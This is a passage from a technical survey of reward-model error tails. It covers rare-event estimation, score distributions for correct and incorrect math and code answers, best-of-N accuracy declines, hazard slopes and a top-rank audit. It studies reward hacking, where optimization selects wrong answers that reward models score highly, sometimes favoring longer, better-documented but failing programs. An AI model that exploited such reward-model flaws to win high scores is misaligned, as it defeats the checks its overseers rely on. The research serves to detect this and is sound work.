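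Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both did worse than importance sampling. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and barely did better than guessing the same probability for every token. The better one split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different texts as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

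That ranking depended on how they measured error. Their error measure is undefined for estimates of zero, and many estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) pointed out that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application, and repeated the tests with an error measure that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no text that produced the token. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

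Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered than those from recombining activations. The method did better than recombining, or about equally well, when overestimates and underestimates counted the same, and worse when underestimates counted much more.

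The method needs an assumed distribution of activations, and its accuracy depended heavily on the tail of that distribution. In tuning runs, replacing Student's t-distribution with a normal one typically made the error about five times as large. Even with the t-distribution, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a mismatch between the assumed and actual tails.

Both papers estimate the probability of a single token over random inputs. A reward model's tail concerns whole responses to a given prompt. This is closer to the problem studied by Angell and colleagues (2026), whose work Parulekar and Liu describe. For a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues alter a language model's activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, then reweight those responses to estimate how often the original model would produce them. The same approach could work for high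 reward scores, because a language model assigns an exact probability to any response. But it would underestimate the tail if the altered model rarely produced the responses that account for most of it.

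## Score tails on tasks with known correct answers

Most of the measurements so far describe scores rather than errors. Mathematics and programming tasks show errors more directly, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against tests. V is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

An incorrect response then has error X = U, apart from the reward model's arbitrary constant. The scores of incorrect responses are therefore a direct sample of errors, and their upper tail contains the errors that can mislead an optimizer. A correct response with an enormous score also has a large error, but choosing it does no harm. The labels also show whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

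The labels can be wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss edge cases and that mathematics checkers often accept only some of the valid answers. Wrongly rejecting correct answers matters most in the tail, because those answers often score high. Suppose half of all responses are correct and the checker rejects 1% of those. If 10% of correct answers but only 0.1% of incorrect ones score above some level, about half of the answers labeled incorrect above that level are actually correct.

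### Scores of right and wrong answers

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada used a public data set with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and programming contests. Six open reward models scored the responses: four versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO.

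The paper gives summary statistics for the six reward models on three sets of responses, for a total of 18 combinations. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18. Incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16, and both exceptions came from the same Skywork model. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Reward model | Responses | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Variance, correct | Variance, incorrect | Skewness, incorrect |
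|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.49 | 1.4 | −0.97 |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | −0.77 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Llama 3 8B, MATH | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | 0.41 |
| Allen Institute | Pythia 12B, MATH | −3.8 | −5.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.35 |

Yano and colleagues interpret the larger variance as a sign that incorrect answers may dominate the highest scores, but the skewness weakens this interpretation. The scores of incorrect answers clearly skew left in 11 of the 16 combinations and skew right in only four. Where they skew left, much of the extra variance comes from very low scores, which best-of-N never selects.

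*UniScale* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 105,840 scored answers to 210 questions. The scores of incorrect answers were spread out rather than systematically too high. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one about 81% of the time. That is reassuring for small N, but a wide spread among incorrect answers causes trouble when N is large.

### Fits to whole distributions

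For the MATH problems that Pythia 12B had answered, Yano and colleagues also fitted nine families of distributions to the scores, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The table shows, for the four Skywork models, the share of fits to incorrect-answer scores that passed the Anderson–Darling test.

| Reward model | Normal | Student's t | Skew-normal | Skew-t | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
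| Skywork Llama 8B | 45% | 48% | 67% | 63% | 3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% | 35% | 0% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 20% | 21% | 55% | 52% | 1% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 9% | 9% | 41% | 34% | 2% |

Even the best family in this table fails on a third to more than half of the problems, and the passes provide little information about the tail. The paper still concludes that standard families describe reward scores reasonably well.

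The normal distribution and Student's t passed at nearly the same rates. The t family includes power-law tails and approaches the normal as its degrees of freedom grow, so allowing a heavier tail barely improved the fit. Allowing skewness improved it much more. The normal therefore fits poorly mainly because it is symmetric, and we can't infer from this how fast the right tail falls. The Laplace distribution, which is exponential on both sides of a sharp central peak, almost always failed. Its peak could easily be the reason, so these failures aren't evidence against an exponential tail.

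The samples were also small. The paper's fit statistics imply that each fit used about 300 incorrect answers, so the top 5% contains only about 15. A generalized Pareto fit to 15 exceedances would estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.26, which is too large to distinguish a power law with exponent 3 from an exponential.

The Anderson–Darling test gives extra weight to the ends of a distribution, but not enough to change this. The largest of m scores contributes −ln(1 − Z)/m to the statistic, where Z is the fitted probability of a smaller score. With m = 300, a score 7 standard deviations above the mean of a fitted normal contributes 0.09, and the test rejects normality only when the statistic exceeds about 0.75. One wrong answer with a score that high would therefore hardly affect the result, although best-of-300 would choose it.

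The data set could support a much better measurement. If 7,000 of the 10,000 responses to a problem are incorrect, the top 5% of the incorrect ones provide 350 exceedances, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over a hundred such problems would make sampling noise negligible. The main remaining difficulty would be the bias from using a finite threshold.

### A decline with light tails

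Best-of-N accuracy can rise and then fall even without heavy-tailed errors, as Yano and colleagues show using normal scores. In their example, correct answers' scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers' scores have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2·ln n), so at large n the standard deviation matters more than the mean.

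If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger standard deviation, best-of-N helps at first and later selects wrong answers almost every time. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2·(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This approximation ignores how many of the responses are correct. In simulations with normal scores, it agreed well with the N at which accuracy peaked.

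For example, suppose half of all responses are correct. Scores for correct responses are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for incorrect responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The formula gives a crossover at N = 7.4. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a response with a given score is correct.

| Score | Responses scoring higher | Probability correct |
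|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 69% |
| 3 | 1 in 44 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 in 390 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,300 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 in 63,000 | 2% |

Every distribution in this example is normal, so the hazard slope of the scores is infinite. An analyst with a perfect estimate of the tail would call it light and miss the problem.

KL-regularized training fails in the same way here. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy reweights responses by exp(U/β), which changes the log-odds of a correct response by 1/β − 0.625/β². Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% at β = 1.25 but falls to 0.25% at β = 0.25. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kwa and colleagues on light tails, because the theorem assumes that error and true value are independent, and in this example the error varies more when the answer is wrong.

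Yano and colleagues also compare means and variances within individual problems. The last column below shows the behavior that follows if the scores are normally distributed.

| Higher mean | Larger variance | Share of problems | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 18% | rises |
| Correct | Incorrect | 71% | rises, then falls toward zero |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 10% | falls toward zero |
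| Incorrect | Correct | 1% | falls, then rises |

The 71% probably overstates the danger, because it counts variance from low scores and because the crossover may be too far away to matter for many problems. With the summary statistics given earlier, the formula gives a crossover of about 20 for RAMO on GSM8K, a few hundred for Skywork Qwen3 1.7B, and more than 10⁴⁰ for the Allen Institute's model on Pythia's answers. Small differences in variance change the crossover enormously because the exponent depends on 1/(σ_w − σ_c)².

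The paper's stopping rule gives some idea of how well the formula works on real scores. The rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the unlabeled scores, treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling at the estimated N*. In the cases the paper classes as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork Qwen3 8B peaked at 16% and fell to 5% with a budget of 8,192 responses. The rule raised the 5% to 9%, recovering about a third of the loss. Fitting the mixture without labels may explain some of the remaining loss.

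### The hazard slope and the limit of best-of-N

With independent errors, the tail does decide where best-of-N ends up. Gui and colleagues prove this for bounded true values. Let λ be the hazard slope of the error, defined through the slope of its log-density, which gives the same limit when it exists. As N grows, the expected true value of the selected response approaches

E[V·exp(λV)]/E[exp(λV)]

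where the averages are over unselected responses.

The proof compares the true values that could have produced the same extreme score s. A response with true value v needs an error of s − v to reach s, so the probability of v given s is proportional to the prior probability of v times f(s − v), where f is the density of the error. Far into the tail, f(s − v) is close to f(s)·exp(λv), so each extra point of true value multiplies the weight on the prior probability by about exp(λ).

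When an answer is either right or wrong, the log-odds of being right increase by λ. The table applies this to a problem where 30% of responses are correct and a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one.

| Error distribution | Hazard slope | Limiting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 0.5 | 2 | 76% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 54% |
| Student's t, Pareto or lognormal | 0 | 30% |

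Normal errors lead to the best possible value, Laplace errors lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors lead back to the average of unselected responses. The boundary is the same as for the KL divergence.

The theorem describes only the limit. Gui and colleagues also prove that, with independent errors, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that the slope of its logarithm never increases. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but many other light-tailed errors don't, so a decline as N grows doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, even when errors are independent of correctness.

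The probability that a response is correct can fall as its score rises, even when the error has a light tail. Suppose half of all responses are correct and earn one extra point. The error is normal with standard deviation 1 for 95% of responses and 5 for the rest, regardless of correctness. A response that scores 3 has an 88% probability of being correct, but one that scores 6 has only a 55% probability. One response in 37 scores above 3, and one in 150 scores above 6. Because the tail is light, the probability must eventually approach 100%, but at a score of 20 it has recovered only to 69%. About one response in 400,000 scores above 20, so an experiment with a few thousand responses would show only the decline.

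### Errors that depend on true value

The conclusion for normal errors reverses if their variance depends on true value. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N then converges to the true value with the largest error variance, provided there is no tie. It therefore ends up selecting the worst responses if their scores vary the most.

This follows from the log-density of a score s for a response with true value v and error standard deviation σ(v). For large s, the largest term is −s²/(2σ(v)²), while v appears directly only in smaller terms, starting with s·v/σ(v)². When s is large enough, any difference in σ therefore affects the log-density more than every difference in v. The normal-distribution example from Yano and colleagues is the case with two true values.

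Gui and colleagues tested this in simulations with true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In one set, the standard deviation of the error was 7.4 times as large at the bottom of the range as at the top. The average true value of the selected responses fell significantly within N = 512 at four of the six correlations between score and true value. In the worst case, the average peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94. The peak could not have exceeded 1.73, so the average ended below 0, which is the average for random responses. When the standard deviation instead increased with true value, the average was still rising at N = 512 at all six correlations.

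High average accuracy did not prevent the failure. In one of the four failing cases, the score ranked a randomly chosen pair of responses correctly 83% of the time.

When each answer is either correct or incorrect, we don't need to assume anything about independence or tail shape. Let Λ(s) be the density of scores at s among correct answers divided by the density at s among incorrect ones. The log-odds that a response with score s is correct equal the log-odds for all responses plus ln Λ(s). As N grows, best-of-N accuracy therefore approaches 100% if Λ(s) grows without limit as s increases, and 0% if Λ(s) shrinks to zero.

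The pooled score distribution can't show whether a tail harms best-of-N, because that depends on this ratio. A heavy tail does no harm if the scores of correct answers have a heavier tail than those of wrong answers, as Yano and colleagues also note, but even a light tail is harmful if it consists mostly of wrong answers.

### An audit of the top ranks

Gui and colleagues turn the ratio into a simple audit. For each prompt, they rank 32 responses by score, take the fraction of the top four that are correct, and subtract the fraction of all 32 that are correct. The average over prompts is the tail excess. If 16 of the 32 responses are correct but only one of the top four is, that prompt contributes 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. A negative average means that the top-scoring responses are correct less often than the full set.

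They computed the tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data from the PPE benchmark. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad multiple-choice test, Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following. Each task had about 500 prompts, and the responses came from four language models.

Six of the 65 pairings of task and reward model had negative tail excess, all of them on the programming task. Rank accuracy in the table is the share of correct-incorrect response pairs in which the correct response scores higher.

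| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (an earlier version) | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus 7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

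Only Eurus showed a statistically significant rise and fall. For four of the others, even best-of-2 was worse than a random response.

A rank accuracy below one half also rules out errors that are independent of correctness, apart from sampling noise. If errors were independent and correct answers received any bonus, the difference between two errors would be symmetric around zero, and the correct answer would score higher at least half the time. Starling's rank accuracy on code is 0.387, well below one half, so its failure there comes from errors that depend on correctness, whatever the tail looks like.

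Kwa and colleagues found that the same Starling model's scores on Llama outputs looked light-tailed. Those outputs weren't code, so the two measurements don't conflict, but the apparently light tail didn't indicate that the model would fail in this way.

The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include documentation. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because they didn't test what caused the high scores.

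The result also depends on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models with negative averages, the tail excess also changed sign between language models. A reward model can therefore have opposite results on the same task for different reference distributions, which a single figure would not show.

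The audit can find failures on other tasks. As a check, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scoring rule based on response length, and its tail excess was negative on all five tasks. The six negative results stayed negative under every tie-breaking method they tried. Using the top two responses instead of the top four added one negative result, on the science questions, and using the top eight changed Eurus's tail excess to +0.003.

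To test the audit's predictions, they split the prompts for each pairing into halves, chose a limit on N using one half, and measured the limit's benefit on the other. The benefit was significant in nine of 130 cases, eight of them in programming. In 98% of comparisons between a case with a significant benefit and one without, the case with the benefit had the worse tail excess. Rank accuracy did almost as well, at 97%, a difference within sampling error. The spread of the upper tail of scores, which requires no labels, reached only 36%, worse than guessing. In these data, the shape of the score tail alone therefore did not help predict where best-of-N would fail.

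### Depth and score scale

The top four of 32 responses are the top 12.5%, which is a large fraction to call a tail by the standards of extreme value theory. Adding prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't sample further into the tail for any one prompt. Gui and colleagues therefore do not try to estimate a hazard slope from these data.

Their own experiment sampled more answers per problem. A Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight pairings of reward model and problem set showed a significant decline by N = 256.

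When the reward models were given only the answers, the accuracy of one of them, a Tülu 3 model, peaked at N = 4 on the competition problems and then fell by 6 percentage points. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct less often than average, whereas they had been correct more often than average when the input included the question. But there was no significant decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual conversation format, so the unusual format may have caused the failure, rather than the missing question.

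Accuracy can also drop far beyond N = 256. In the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork Qwen3 8B was 15.7% at N = 32, 16.2% at N = 256 and 15.3% at N = 1,024, before it fell to 4.9% at N = 8,192. An audit with 32 responses would have missed this decline. The 4.9% figure needs some caution, because most samples of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 contain the same top-scoring response. If Yano and colleagues chose these cases by their final accuracy, they partly selected problems on which that response happened to be wrong. Over all problems, accuracy with the same reward model was still rising, from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192.

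The audit's other limit is that it uses only ranks, while KL-regularized training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose that 16 of 32 responses are correct and that the top four contain three correct answers and one wrong one. The tail excess for this prompt is +0.25, a good result, whether the wrong answer scores 5.1 or 100. But the two scores lead to very different policies if the other responses all score about 5 and the KL penalty has weight 1. With a score of 100, the wrong answer's probability grows by a factor of about exp(95) relative to the others, so the optimal policy over these responses chooses it almost every time.
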